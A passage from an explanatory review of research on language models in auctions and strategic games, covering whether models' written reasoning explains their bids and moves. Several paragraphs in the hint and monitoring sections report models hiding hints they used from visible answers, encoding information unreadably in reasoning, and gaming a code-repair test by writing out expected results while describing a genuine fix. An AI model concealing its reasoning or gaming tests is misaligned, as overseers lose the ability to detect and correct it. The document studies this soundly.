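The new wording doesn't seem to be hopelessly confusing. Shah and colleagues cite experiments by Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023), who gave people a similar description and found no reliable effect on their bids. The four older models also bid about as badly as before, missing the value by an average of $3.55 compared with $3.20, though they had less accuracy to lose. Asking Sonnet what the winner would pay, given some example bids, would help show whether it misread the description. If it named the right price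 and still bid $20, misreading couldn't be the cause.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini passed a harder test than the standard auction, so they probably do not depend on the phrase "second-highest". But the test used only one rewording, and both models may have recognised it, because a similar description appeared in the 2023 experiments, which were published before OpenAI released either model. A stronger test would use many new descriptions. It would include some that resemble a second-price auction but have a different payment rule, because a model that always bids its value would pass every second-price rewording.

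Sonnet's play in the clock auction also changed with the wording of the prompt. It dropped out at prices that averaged $0.49 from its values when the prompt described independent values, and $2.12 from them when the prompt described values that tend to rise and fall together. In both cases, the best strategy is to stay in until the price reaches one's value.

### First-price and common-value auctions

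Shah and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini doesn't bid its value in every auction. If it did, its success with the second-price rule would be weaker evidence that it understood the auction. They first drafted their study in 2024 and revised it in September 2026, and three of them also worked on the study by Zhu and colleagues, so the two studies aren't fully independent. The table shows average errors as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only an estimate of its value.

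| Auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% | 38.2% |
| Second price, private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 54.9% |
| First price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| Second price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 14.8% | 32.3% |

With private values, GPT-5 mini bid two-thirds of its value under the first-price rule and its full value under the second-price rule, almost without error. It therefore responded to the payment rule, since no single habit could have produced both sets of bids. But both formulas are standard textbook material, and this comparison doesn't include the less familiar third-price auction.

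Common-value auctions are harder because winning is bad news about the estimate. Suppose each bidder's estimate is wrong by a random amount, equally likely to be anywhere from ε too low to ε too high. A typical estimate is right on average, but the highest of n estimates is too high by an average of

ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

If estimates can be wrong by $10 either way, the highest of three is $5 too high on average, and the highest of seven is $7.50 too high. A bidder who doesn't allow for this tends to win when they have overestimated the item's value, which economists call the **winner's curse**. Bidding up to one's estimate therefore isn't safe here, even under the second-price rule.

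GPT-4o suffered from the winner's curse in Shah and colleagues' auctions. Its average profit after winning fell as the number of bidders rose.

| Bidders | First price | Second price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | $1.30 |
| 5 | −$4.40 | $0.07 |
| 6 | −$5.46 | −$2.82 |
| 7 | −$5.55 | −$2.83 |

In common-value auctions, GPT-5 mini made smaller errors than GPT-4o but was no longer close to equilibrium. This is some evidence that it handles the familiar formulas better than the reasoning behind them, since the principle of choosing the most profitable bid is the same in both kinds of auction.

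The size of its errors is uncertain. Shah and colleagues had only 30 observations for each common-value format, and they used a profit-based standard that isn't comparable with the one for private values. The usual equilibrium formula also assumes that the range of possible item values is wide compared with the errors in the estimates. In these auctions the item was always worth between $20 and $29, while estimates could be wrong by $20 in either direction.

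### Bidding like people

Shah and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the auctions that are hard for people are also hard for models. They ranked five private-value formats by the size of the errors and compared each model's ranking with people's. The rank correlation was 0.60 for GPT-4o, and 0.67 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the four formats with enough data. All three models did worse in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do, while Llama 3 8B did the reverse. GPT-5 mini made too few private-value errors for a meaningful ranking.

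A shared ranking could arise because some auctions require harder calculations, or because models imitate human behaviour described in their training text. The direction of the errors is evidence against simple imitation, since people usually bid too much in second-price auctions, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini usually bid too little. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku, like people, erred mostly by bidding too much.

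Shah and colleagues estimated the human figures from published averages. The first-price figure is hard to accept. They attribute it to people bidding almost their full value, which would leave winners with almost no profit, but in their analysis of the direction of errors, about a third of people's non-equilibrium bids are too low.

GPT-4o also responded to the auction's closing rule. Shah and colleagues simulated an eBay-style auction with three bidders and ten bidding periods. When the auction had a fixed end, the winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. When a late bid could extend the auction, this happened in 2 of 30. Real bidders differed in the same way between eBay, which had a fixed end, and early Amazon, which allowed extensions. GPT-4o therefore adjusted its timing to the closing rule much more than it adjusted its bids to the payment rule.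 But last-minute bidding on eBay is a well-known tactic, so recall could explain this result too.

### Auctions in a longer game

In most real auctions, bidders have to work out what an item is worth rather than being given a value. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tests this with a card game in which four players collect sets of animals through auctions and secret trades. A player's score is the total value of their completed sets multiplied by the number of sets. Three sets worth 1,250 points in total score 3,750, more than the 3,600 for two sets worth 1,800. The same card can therefore be worth far more to one player than to another.

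Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven low-cost models and three simple programs. Gemini 3 Flash did best, winning 72.9% of its games in the main comparison. A program that tracked every visible card and payment came second, ahead of the other six models. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash paid far more than a card's face value to complete its fourth set and gained about 1,800 points. A tester who compared its bid with the face value would have counted this good decision as an error.

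Bidding more money than one has is a mistake under any strategy, and it forced players to reveal their wealth and restart the auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did this in 1.2% of auctions, the highest rate, and finished last. The programs and Gemini 3 Flash never did it.

Other behaviour is harder to judge. DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. The model seems to have mistaken its own bid for a rival's, but Müller and Müller warn that a player might also raise because it expects a rival to bid. Three of the seven models made about 75% of their bids when they already held the highest one, though the programs did the same in 59% to 67% of theirs. Müller and Müller also ran every model at low reasoning effort, so their results show how cheap models bid in long games, but give little evidence of what the strongest models could do with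 more reasoning effort.

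## Whether a model's stated reasoning explains its choice

When Claude Sonnet 5 bid too little in the reworded second-price auction, many of its plans contained the formula for a first-price auction. A tester who saw only the bids would have had to guess at the cause. Researchers disagree about how much to trust such reasoning. Some think it shows, at least roughly, how the model decided. Others treat it as another output, and think a tester must establish separately whether it describes what produced the choice.

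Reading a model's reasoning is attractive because it can suggest why the model made a choice. In GENSTRAT, Shadarevian and colleagues looked at the reasoning that several models wrote while playing a small card game with a jack, a queen and a king. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both derived the equilibrium correctly but played differently because they expected different things of their opponents. DeepSeek V3.1 called every bet when it held the queen. In its reasoning, it gave the bettor an even chance of holding the jack or the king, and calling is profitable at those odds. If this reasoning explains its choice, DeepSeek calculated correctly from a bad guess about its opponents.

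A model trained on huge quantities of human explanation can write a sensible argument for a move even if it chose the move in some other way. A sensible argument is therefore only weak evidence that the model used that argument to choose.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithful reasoning by the route that information takes. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer by way of the chain. In unfaithful reasoning, some of the influence goes straight from the prompt to the answer and leaves no trace in the text. This gives three requirements:

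- **Sufficiency.** The chain determines the answer. Formally, H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the chain, is low.
- **Completeness.** The prompt adds almost nothing for someone who has already read the chain. Formally, I(P; A | C), the further information that the prompt gives about the answer, is close to zero.
- **Necessity.** Changing the chain changes the answer.

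Suppose half of the prompts for the bidder who values an item at $30 also mention an expert who recommends bidding $25. The model bids $25 when it sees the recommendation and $30 when it doesn't. In both cases it writes the same plan, which is to weigh the possible profit against the chance of winning. Someone who reads only the plan can't tell which of two equally likely bids the model made, which is one bit of uncertainty, so the plan isn't sufficient. Reading the prompt as well removes the whole bit, because the prompt shows whether there was a recommendation and the plan doesn't, so the plan isn't complete either.

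Now suppose that the plan ends with the words "I will bid $30". The reader knows the bid, so H(A | C) is zero. The plan then counts as complete too, because

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

and the prompt can't remove uncertainty that has already gone. (Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, but perfect sufficiency implies completeness.) A plan can therefore meet the first two requirements just by announcing the bid, whatever the reason for it.

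Testing necessity requires an experiment. A tester could change "$30" to "$20" in the plan and let the model continue from there. If the model still bids $30, the bid didn't depend on that part of the plan. If it bids $20, the plan controls the bid, but the tester has learned only that the model carries out the plan it is given. The model could have written the original plan after comparing payoffs, recalling a textbook or treating the value as a spending limit. All three requirements concern whether the answer comes from the text, so they don't settle how the model arrived at the text.

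### Turning plans into data

The largest body of evidence on strategic plans comes from Zhu and colleagues, who ran auctions with four older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B) and collected 21,990 plans. They asked for a plan of at most 50 words before each action, but the median length was 68 words. Their main analysis uses the 14,073 plans for sealed second-price auctions. About 40% of these duplicated another plan by the same model for the same value and prompt, so the researchers repeated the analysis on the 8,839 distinct plans and got the same main results.

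A program checked each plan for eighteen kinds of wording, such as a claim that a strategy is dominant, a correct statement of the payment rule or a worry about overpaying. The researchers first searched for phrases from economic theory, such as "no risk" and "can't lose", which the models almost never wrote. They then replaced these with phrases the models did write, such as "overpay", "profit margin" and "buffer".

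Keyword rules miss paraphrases, and these also ignore negation. When GPT-5 wrote that bidding below one's value only increases the chance of losing, the program recorded an intention to bid below value. It made this mistake on 198 of GPT-5's plans, although the bids were all within 50 cents of the item's value.

As a check, Zhu and colleagues had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label 2,573 plans by their main idea without seeing the values or bids. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The program and the model chose the same label for 64% of the plans with six broad categories (kappa 0.55) and for 43% with ten finer ones (kappa 0.36).

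The two methods had particular trouble separating plans to keep a profit margin from plans to avoid overpaying. Claude Haiku put only 6% of the program's "avoid overpaying" plans in that category. The program's estimate that 63% of Gemini's plans followed profit-margin logic is therefore less certain than it looks. No person has labelled a sample by hand, so there is no independent check on which method is more accurate.

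### Prompts that changed the bids or the words

Zhu and colleagues then changed the prompts and measured how far the bids were from the bidders' values and how often the plans contained the kind of wording that the prompt was meant to encourage. The table shows eight of the twenty prompts. Errors are the average distance between bid and value.

| Added to the prompt | Wording counted in the plans | Share of plans | Average error |
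|---|---|---|---|
| The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | The same point | 0% → 0% | $3.20 → $1.95 |
| What happens after winning and after losing | The second-highest price | 33% → 33% | $3.20 → $1.29 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | Worst cases | 2% → 43% | $3.24 → $3.07 |
| Rule out dominated bids | Dominance | 0% → 21% | $3.24 → $2.88 |
| Predict what the others will do | Opponents | 28% → 43% | $3.16 → $3.93 |
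| Every bidder is rational, and all know it | Opponents | 28% → 12% | $3.16 → $2.13 |
| You dislike risk | Risk | 29% → 99% | $3.20 → $4.71 |
| You like risk | Aggressive bidding | 6% → 66% | $3.20 → $3.49 |

The first prompt explains why bidding one's value is safe. It cut the average error by more than a third, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated the explanation. The share of plans that stated the payment rule correctly didn't rise either, going from 3.9% to 2.8%. A reader judging by these plans would have concluded that the models hadn't taken in the explanation.

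By contrast, the worst-case prompt raised the share of plans with worst-case language from 2% to 43%, but the average error fell by only 17 cents, which is well within chance variation. Within that average, Claude and Gemma bid better, while Gemini and GPT-4o bid worse. Among the plans written after this prompt, those that discussed the worst case had errors about as large as those that didn't. Much of the new language probably just repeats the prompt, which uses the term "worst-case" itself.

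Two prompts, one telling the model to predict the other bidders and one telling it to dislike risk, changed both its words and its bids. These changes remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested. Both prompts made the bids worse, and no prompt clearly improved both words and bids.

The evidence for the two improvements at the top of the table is only moderately strong. Zhu and colleagues had chosen both as main comparisons. Errors fell in all four models, and the p-values were 0.015 and 0.017. After correction for all twenty prompts, both p-values are 0.068, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Neither effect was significant in a stricter test that grouped the data by model, though a test with only four models has little power.

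The word limit or the keyword rule could also explain why the 600 plans seem to lack a reason that bidding one's value is safe. A model limited to 50 words may leave out a point that the prompt has just made, and the keyword rule for that point is narrow, matching only 3 of the 21,990 plans. Claude Haiku applied a broader test and still found such an explanation in only 2.7% of the plans it read from these four models.

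The models may also have followed the prompt's advice to treat the bid as a maximum price without using the explanation, in which case their plans were accurate in omitting it. The experiment separates better bids from better explanations, but it can't distinguish a model that understood the argument without reporting it from one that followed a rule of thumb that happens to work.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement could have come through the wording they measured. For the first prompt, the best estimate was close to zero and the upper limit was 35%. For the second, the upper limit was 15%. These limits depend on the statistical method's assumptions and apply only to the measured wording, so they don't bound what the models understood but didn't write down.

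The results apply to the four older models. Newer models explain their bids far more often. Claude Haiku judged that 45% of the plans by GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a reason why bidding one's value is safe. These models already bid almost perfectly under the standard wording, so the prompts had almost no errors to correct. A formal argument doesn't guarantee a good bid, either. Claude Sonnet 5's average error was $1.55 in plans with a formal derivation and zero in the rest, because some of its derivations were for the wrong auction.

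### How a plan can predict a bid without explaining it

The same study contains the best evidence that plans matter. The four older models included a dollar amount in 80% to 93% of their plans, and the bid almost always matched it. Across the models, the correlation between the two was 0.97 to 0.99, and the average gap ranged from 28 cents for Gemma and GPT-4o to 82 cents for Claude. When a model wrote in its plan that it would bid below, at or above the value, it did so 83% to 98% of the time.

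The models' bids generally follow their plans, and most of the mistakes are already in the plan before the model bids. When Gemini planned to bid $43.90 for an item worth $44, it bid $43.90. A monitor that read the plan could have predicted the error and stopped the bid.

Reading the plan would still not have shown why Gemini chose $43.90. Once the plan states an amount, the model only has to copy it into the bid, so the two will match almost perfectly however the amount was chosen. The plan does give a reason for the low figure, which is to keep a profit if the bid wins. But Gemini might have produced the figure out of habit and then added the reason that usually accompanies such figures in its training text.

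In the prompt experiments, bids became more accurate after the first prompt. Bids follow the amounts stated in the plans, so those amounts presumably became more accurate too, but the measured reasons changed little. A plan's stated decision can therefore be reliable even when its stated reasons aren't.

Knowing a model's stated reasons also helps only a little in predicting the size of its error. The model and the type of prompt together accounted for 17.6% of the variation in bid errors, and adding all eighteen kinds of wording raised this to 25.1%.

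After the first prompt, the few plans that correctly stated the payment rule had bidding errors that were $1.40 smaller on average. Stating the rule may not have caused the difference, since a model may state it more often in auctions it would have handled well anyway. Zhu and colleagues don't treat the difference as causal.

### Reasoning and winnings in card games

Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether models that reason about the right things win more. They used Gemini 3 Flash to score the reasoning behind 9,778 moves, mostly from the GENSTRAT tournament. The scorer saw the rulebook, the player's prompt, the full reply and the move, and gave 0 to 3 points for each of three kinds of reasoning:

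- **The player's own cards.** A reply scores 0 if it doesn't use the hand as evidence, and 3 if it combines several pieces of private information with numerical estimates.
- **Planning.** A reply scores 0 if it considers only the current move, and 3 if it works through two or more "if this, then that" steps.
- **The opponent.** A reply scores 0 if it ignores the opponent, and 3 if it considers what the opponent expects the player to do.

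The scorer rated what the model wrote about and was not told to judge whether the move was good. Shadarevian and colleagues then compared the scores with each match's final chip margin. They expected each kind of reasoning to matter most in games that require it, and two of the three kinds did. In the one-third of games where a player's own cards matter most, an extra point for reasoning about the cards was worth 1.15 chips more than in other games. In the one-third where good moves depend most on how the rest of the deal unfolds, an extra point for planning was worth 0.93 chips more than in other games.

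Reasoning about the opponent showed no such pattern. The value of an extra point differed by only 0.08 chips, with a standard error of 0.21, between the games where the opponent's strategy matters most and those where it matters least. This may be because each match was a single deal against an unidentified opponent, so a model had little to base its predictions on. The auction models also gained nothing from predicting their rivals, but in their case the reason was that the best bid in a second-price auction doesn't depend on what rivals do.

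Shadarevian and colleagues note that these are associations. In their example, the player's hand decides the result of a move. The model is likely to discuss its hand because the hand matters, and the same strong hand may win the chips. The analysis allowed for some models being better overall, but that doesn't remove differences between the deals. The chip margin also covers the whole match, so it reflects luck and every other move as well as the one whose reasoning was scored.

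The result also depends on the choice of complexity measures. When the researchers used the six preliminary measures from their selection of games, neither pattern was statistically significant. The choice of scorer mattered less. Four models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families scored the same 869 pieces of reasoning, and each set of scores produced the same overall patterns. The patterns are therefore unlikely to be due to one scorer's bias, but this agreement can't show that the reasoning caused the winnings.

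Testing whether a model's stated reasoning explains its choice would require changing the reasoning while keeping the deal the same. The comparison of low and high reasoning effort came closest, but it changed how much the models reasoned rather than what they reasoned about.

### Hints that change an answer

A model's stated plan for an auction is hard to check because nobody knows what determined its bid. Researchers can avoid this problem by introducing a known influence. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

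Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions from academic and science exams. Young used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, a previous answer and information from a leaked source. In about 10,000 of the 41,832 runs, the model's answer followed the hint. The share of these runs in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young repeated the design of Chen and colleagues (2025), who found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

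Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In an auction problem, a familiar phrase such as "second-highest bid" is a helpful cue. If the same pattern holds there, a model that relied on the phrase might never mention it, which would make recall hard to detect from its stated reasoning.

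Many reasoning models write their working in a separate "thinking" text before the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) uses the same data to compare the two texts. Young took 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and searched both texts for words related to the hint. Such words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

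DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which acknowledged hints most often in the first analysis, left them out of its visible answer in 92.5% of cases after mentioning them in its thinking. None of the 819 visible answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint, although hint-related words appeared in 93% of its thinking texts. The auction plans in Zhu and colleagues' study were part of the visible reply. A reasoning model such as GPT-5 may do most of its reasoning before it writes the plan, so its plan may be closer to the visible answers in Young's study than to the thinking texts.

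The percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. A language model used as a judge classified the reasoning as acknowledging the professor's influence in 53.9% of cases, one of the lowest rates for any hint. The keyword search found a matching word in 97.6% of the professor cases. But reasoning that mentions the professor is faithful only if it also acknowledges that the professor's opinion decided the answer. Some of the keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", could also appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint.

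Jia and colleagues checked their measures of faithfulness by comparing two open models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so a good measure should rate Qwen as more faithful. The sufficiency measure did, as did two measures of how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the chain of thought.

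One measure of necessity ranked the two models in the wrong order. It compares a model's answers with and without access to its own chain of thought, and a larger change is supposed to mean that the chain matters more. Qwen's answers changed less than the other model's. Jia and colleagues concluded that this measure is unreliable on its own, but it may instead be that a model can admit to a hint without depending on its written reasoning, or the reverse. With only two models, any measure also had an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck.

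### Problems that need written working

A hint gives the answer away, so a model can use it without any working, but many problems do require working. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the intermediate steps, those steps must contain information that determines the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning can be informative in such cases even if the same model doesn't mention simple hints it has used.

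By this argument, the standard second-price auction is close to the worst place to look for informative reasoning, because the right bid already appears in the prompt. GPT-5 bid correctly with or without a formal argument in its plan. In Zhu and colleagues' ascending clock auctions, Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped out an average of 27 cents away from its value when it stated the rule for leaving and 43 cents away when it didn't, so it could follow the rule reasonably well without writing it down.

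A third-price bid of twice one's value, or a mixed equilibrium for an unfamiliar 5×5 matrix, should be a better case for testing whether the stated reasoning contributes to the answer. A tester could ask for the answer alone, then ask again with working allowed. If a model succeeds only with working, it is probably using the text to reach its answer, and changing a number halfway through should change the result. Even then, a reader might misread the text. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode information in their reasoning in ways that a human reader wouldn't notice.

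For many purposes, an overseer doesn't need a full account of the computation. Researchers call reasoning **monitorable** if an observer can use it to detect a behaviour of interest, such as cheating on a test, even if the reasoning is incomplete. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its strongest released model, is less monitorable.

Training can affect how much a model discloses. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that when training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Jia and colleagues tried to increase disclosure by altering the training updates to favour the route through the written reasoning over the direct route from prompt to answer. In one of their tasks, repairing faulty code, a model can cheat by writing out a table of the expected test results while its reasoning describes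 an ordinary bug fix. They report that their changes made such shortcuts more visible in the reasoning, in open models with 1 to 12 billion weights.

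## Whether choices alone can identify how a model decides

A model's stated reasoning may leave out what determined its answer, so many researchers study its choices instead. They test several theories of how a player decides to see which best predicts those choices, as economists do with people. This method can reject theories, but it can't prove that the model uses a particular decision process, however many choices the researchers collect.

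Suppose a model has answered 1,000 test problems, and a process that compares payoffs would have given the same answers. A table that lists the 1,000 problems with their answers fits equally well. So does a process that compares payoffs on those problems and picks the first option on all others. Such alternatives exist for any finite set of choices, so a test can distinguish two processes only if they would answer at least one of its problems differently.

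More problems of the same kind may not help. A million second-price auctions couldn't distinguish a model that compares payoffs from one that always bids its value, but one auction with a different payment rule could. (Two models that find the best bid by trial and error and by algebra would agree under every rule. No choice could separate them, though this matters less, since they would also agree on any problem a user might set.)

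The usual reply is that a well-designed test leaves only far-fetched alternative explanations of how a model decides. There are about 9 × 10³¹ different 5×5 matrices of whole numbers from −9 to 9, far more than any model could store, so a model that solves newly drawn ones must be using a procedure that works on many matrices. A tester can then rule out simple procedures by choosing matrices on which they fail.

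This is a good answer to the lookup table objection. But it assumes that a model's procedure doesn't change abruptly between tested and untested problems, which the choices can't confirm. Claude Sonnet 5 bid perfectly in the standard second-price auction but badly once researchers reworded the payment rule, so the assumption sometimes fails for language models.

### A guess of 33

In one guessing game, many players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33.3. If the others all expect this and choose 33.3, the best guess is 22.2. Another step gives 14.8, and the guesses keep shrinking toward 0, which is what everyone chooses at equilibrium.

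In one common game, players pick a number from 0 to 100 and try to guess two-thirds of the average. A model that guesses 33 may have taken one step of reasoning from 50, or it may have recalled the number, which appears in most explanations of the game. Changing the factor from two-thirds to something else can distinguish these two possibilities.

| Process | Factor 2/3 | Factor 0.8 | Factor 4/3 |
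|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls "33" | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Takes one step from 50 | 33.3 | 40 | 66.7 |
| Takes two steps from 50 | 22.2 | 32 | 88.9 |
| Takes three steps from 50 | 14.8 | 25.6 | 100 |
| Recalls that the solution is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the step until the guess stops changing | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Changing the factor in the guessing game from 2/3 to 0.8 makes one step of reasoning give 40 instead of 33, so a model that still guesses 33 has probably remembered it. But two steps now give 32, so a tester who accepts any guess within 5% of that would count a remembered 33 as two steps of reasoning. The equilibrium is also still 0, so the new factor can't show whether a model that answers 0 worked out that answer or remembered it. A factor above 1 works better for that, because the steps then lead up to 100.

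A guess of 40 shows that the model used the new factor, but not that it thought about the other players, because it may have only learned to multiply 50 by the factor. The tester could check by telling the model that the others' guesses will average 80, which makes 64 the best guess. A model that had learned to multiply the expected average by the factor would also pass this test, but that is the correct way to find the best reply in this game, so it isn't clear what further evidence a tester could require.

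### Level-k reasoning and quantal response

The steps in the guessing game are an example of **level-k reasoning**, a theory that economists developed in the 1990s to explain why people often don't play equilibrium strategies. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, for example at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the guessing game with factor f, a level-k player chooses 50 × fᵏ.

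In a related theory, the cognitive hierarchy, a player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels, rather than all exactly one level lower.

Another theory assumes that players make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If U(a) is the average payoff from action a, the usual version gives its probability as

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b))

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. This is the logit formula. The number λ measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs. Suppose one action is worth 3 points and the only alternative is worth 2. The player chooses the better one 50% of the time when λ is 0, 73% when λ is 1 and 95% when λ is 3.

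In a **quantal response equilibrium**, every player follows this formula, using average payoffs that reflect the others' mistakes. As λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun give several reasons for caution in reading λ as a measure of rationality. Its value depends on the units, so the same choices give a λ one hundredth as large if the payoffs are in cents instead of dollars. Language models also sample their words with a formula of the same form, in which a temperature setting controls the randomness, so a low λ may reflect that setting. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also cite a result by Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) that quantal response equilibrium has no testable content unless researchers assume a particular form for the mistakes, as the logit formula does.

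### Games in which every level acts differently

Researchers can read a player's level from its choice only if different levels choose differently. Many games don't meet this condition. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) show this in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* with a simplified version of a negotiation game from earlier work. Two players each claim some items from a pool, and both get nothing if their claims overlap. Suppose the pool is five books and three hats, and a level-0 player claims four books and one hat. The best reply is to claim everything else, so level 1 claims one book and two hats. Level 2 then claims four books and one hat, the same as level 0.

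Zhang and Sarkar built four games that avoid this problem. In the most unusual one, five players sit in a ring and each requests a number of points from 1 to 20. Each player receives the points requested, plus 10 points for requesting exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and 3 points for requesting exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. Level 0 requests 20, the maximum. Levels 1 to 9 request 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, and level 10 returns to 20.

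A model that only subtracts 3 at every level gets the jumps wrong, but one that also adds 10 whenever the result falls below 11 reproduces the whole sequence without comparing any payoffs. A model would still have to discover that shortcut in a game it had never seen, so a correct answer is good evidence against recall.

Four models played against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In some trials, the prompt told the model the opponent's level, either by describing how the opponent thinks or by giving the number. In others, the model saw only a history of 30 moves by the opponent. Zhang and Sarkar generated these moves with the logit formula so that they contained some mistakes. The table shows how often each model gave the exact reply the researchers scored as correct, using the least noisy histories.

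| Model | Request game, told / shown | All-pay auction, told / shown | Demand game, told / shown | Ring game, told / shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% / 81.0% | 54.0% / 14.0% | 49.0% / 2.0% | 41.1% / 61.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0% / 90.5% | 92.5% / 10.0% | 83.5% / 1.0% | 86.0% / 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5% / 90.0% | 87.5% / 14.0% | 88.0% / 2.5% | 71.1% / 65.6% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5% / 80.5% | 91.0% / 18.0% | 86.5% / 0.5% | 86.7% / 55.0% |

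When told the opponent's level, Qwen and DeepSeek usually took the right number of steps, even when it was nine or ten. Gemma usually did too, but was less reliable at nine and ten. Above level 4, Sonnet usually stopped one step short, though its individual replies were correct. The shortfall begins at about the point where the prompts switch from describing the opponent's thinking to giving its level as a number, so Sonnet may have counted the levels differently rather than reached a limit, but its choices fit both explanations.

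These trials also test whether a model can follow a chain to the depth the prompt specifies. They don't show how many steps it would take without that instruction.

The low scores from past moves are harder to interpret, because the scored answer isn't always the best reply to the moves the model saw. In the demand game, each player asks for 1 to 20 points. If the requests total 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the player who asked for less gets 80% of their request, and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent should ask for 19, so Zhang and Sarkar scored 18 as the correct reply. But by their noise formula, this opponent asks for 19 only about 41% of the time and often asks for 18, 17 or 16. Against this mix of requests, asking for 18 earns about 5.9 points on average and asking for 15 earns about 10.5, so a model that responded sensibly to the history would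 get no credit.

The same problem may explain a result in the request game. Players receive the 50 to 70 points they ask for, plus 24 if they ask for exactly 2 less than the opponent. A level-9 opponent should ask for 52, so the reply scored as correct is 50. In 64 of 80 trials, the models asked for 70, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to the level-0 choice. But the opponent is noisy and asks for 52 only about three-quarters of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68 points on average, while asking for 70 always earns 70. Against a level-8 opponent, the reply scored as correct still pays more than 70, about 72 points on average, and the models generally gave that reply. Against the level-9 opponent, they may have lost track of the levels or noticed that the bonus was no longer worth the risk.

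Zhang and Sarkar also found that models scored higher in trials where they mentioned in their reasoning that the opponent was thinking about them. Sonnet's accuracy was 40.3% in these trials and 19.3% in the rest. Such reasoning may help, or models may write it more often in the easier games.

### One measure of depth for many games

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025), Jia, Yuan and colleagues estimated reasoning depth for 22 models, the newest from early that year. Each model played 13 matrix games 30 times each. The researchers then fitted a theory that combines the cognitive hierarchy with logit mistakes, choosing the values of its two parameters that made the observed choices most probable. The parameters are τ, the average level of reasoning, and γ, which sets how precisely players at each level respond to payoffs.

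DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini had the highest estimates of τ in most games. But the estimates varied so much between games that they don't look like a stable property of each model. R1's estimate was 0.075 in the basic competitive game and 4.226 in one of the cooperation games. o1's was 4.741 in the basic competitive game and 0.143 in the basic mixed-motive game.

The mixed-motive game that Jia and colleagues print is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which every level above 0 prefers to defect. The choices therefore can't distinguish level 1 from level 5, and τ mostly reflects how often a model defects. A model that analyses the game perfectly but cooperates because it prefers the better joint result looks like one that hardly reasons. If a model defects in all 30 trials, the fit keeps improving as τ rises, so the data give a lower bound for τ but no best estimate.

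Jia and colleagues also read samples of the models' reasoning without knowing which model had written each one. Nearly every sample from o1 described choosing the option with the best worst case. This rule doesn't require estimating how deeply the opponent reasons, yet o1 had the highest τ in their main results. The rule can also produce the same choice as a low level of reasoning. In the competitive game they print, the first row is the best reply to an opponent who chooses at random, and it ties with one other row for the best worst case.

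The fit is still a useful description of what the models chose, and it shows that o1 and R1 respond very differently to competition and cooperation. Calling τ a depth of reasoning assumes that the theory is true of the models, which the fit alone can't establish.

### Separating beliefs from choices

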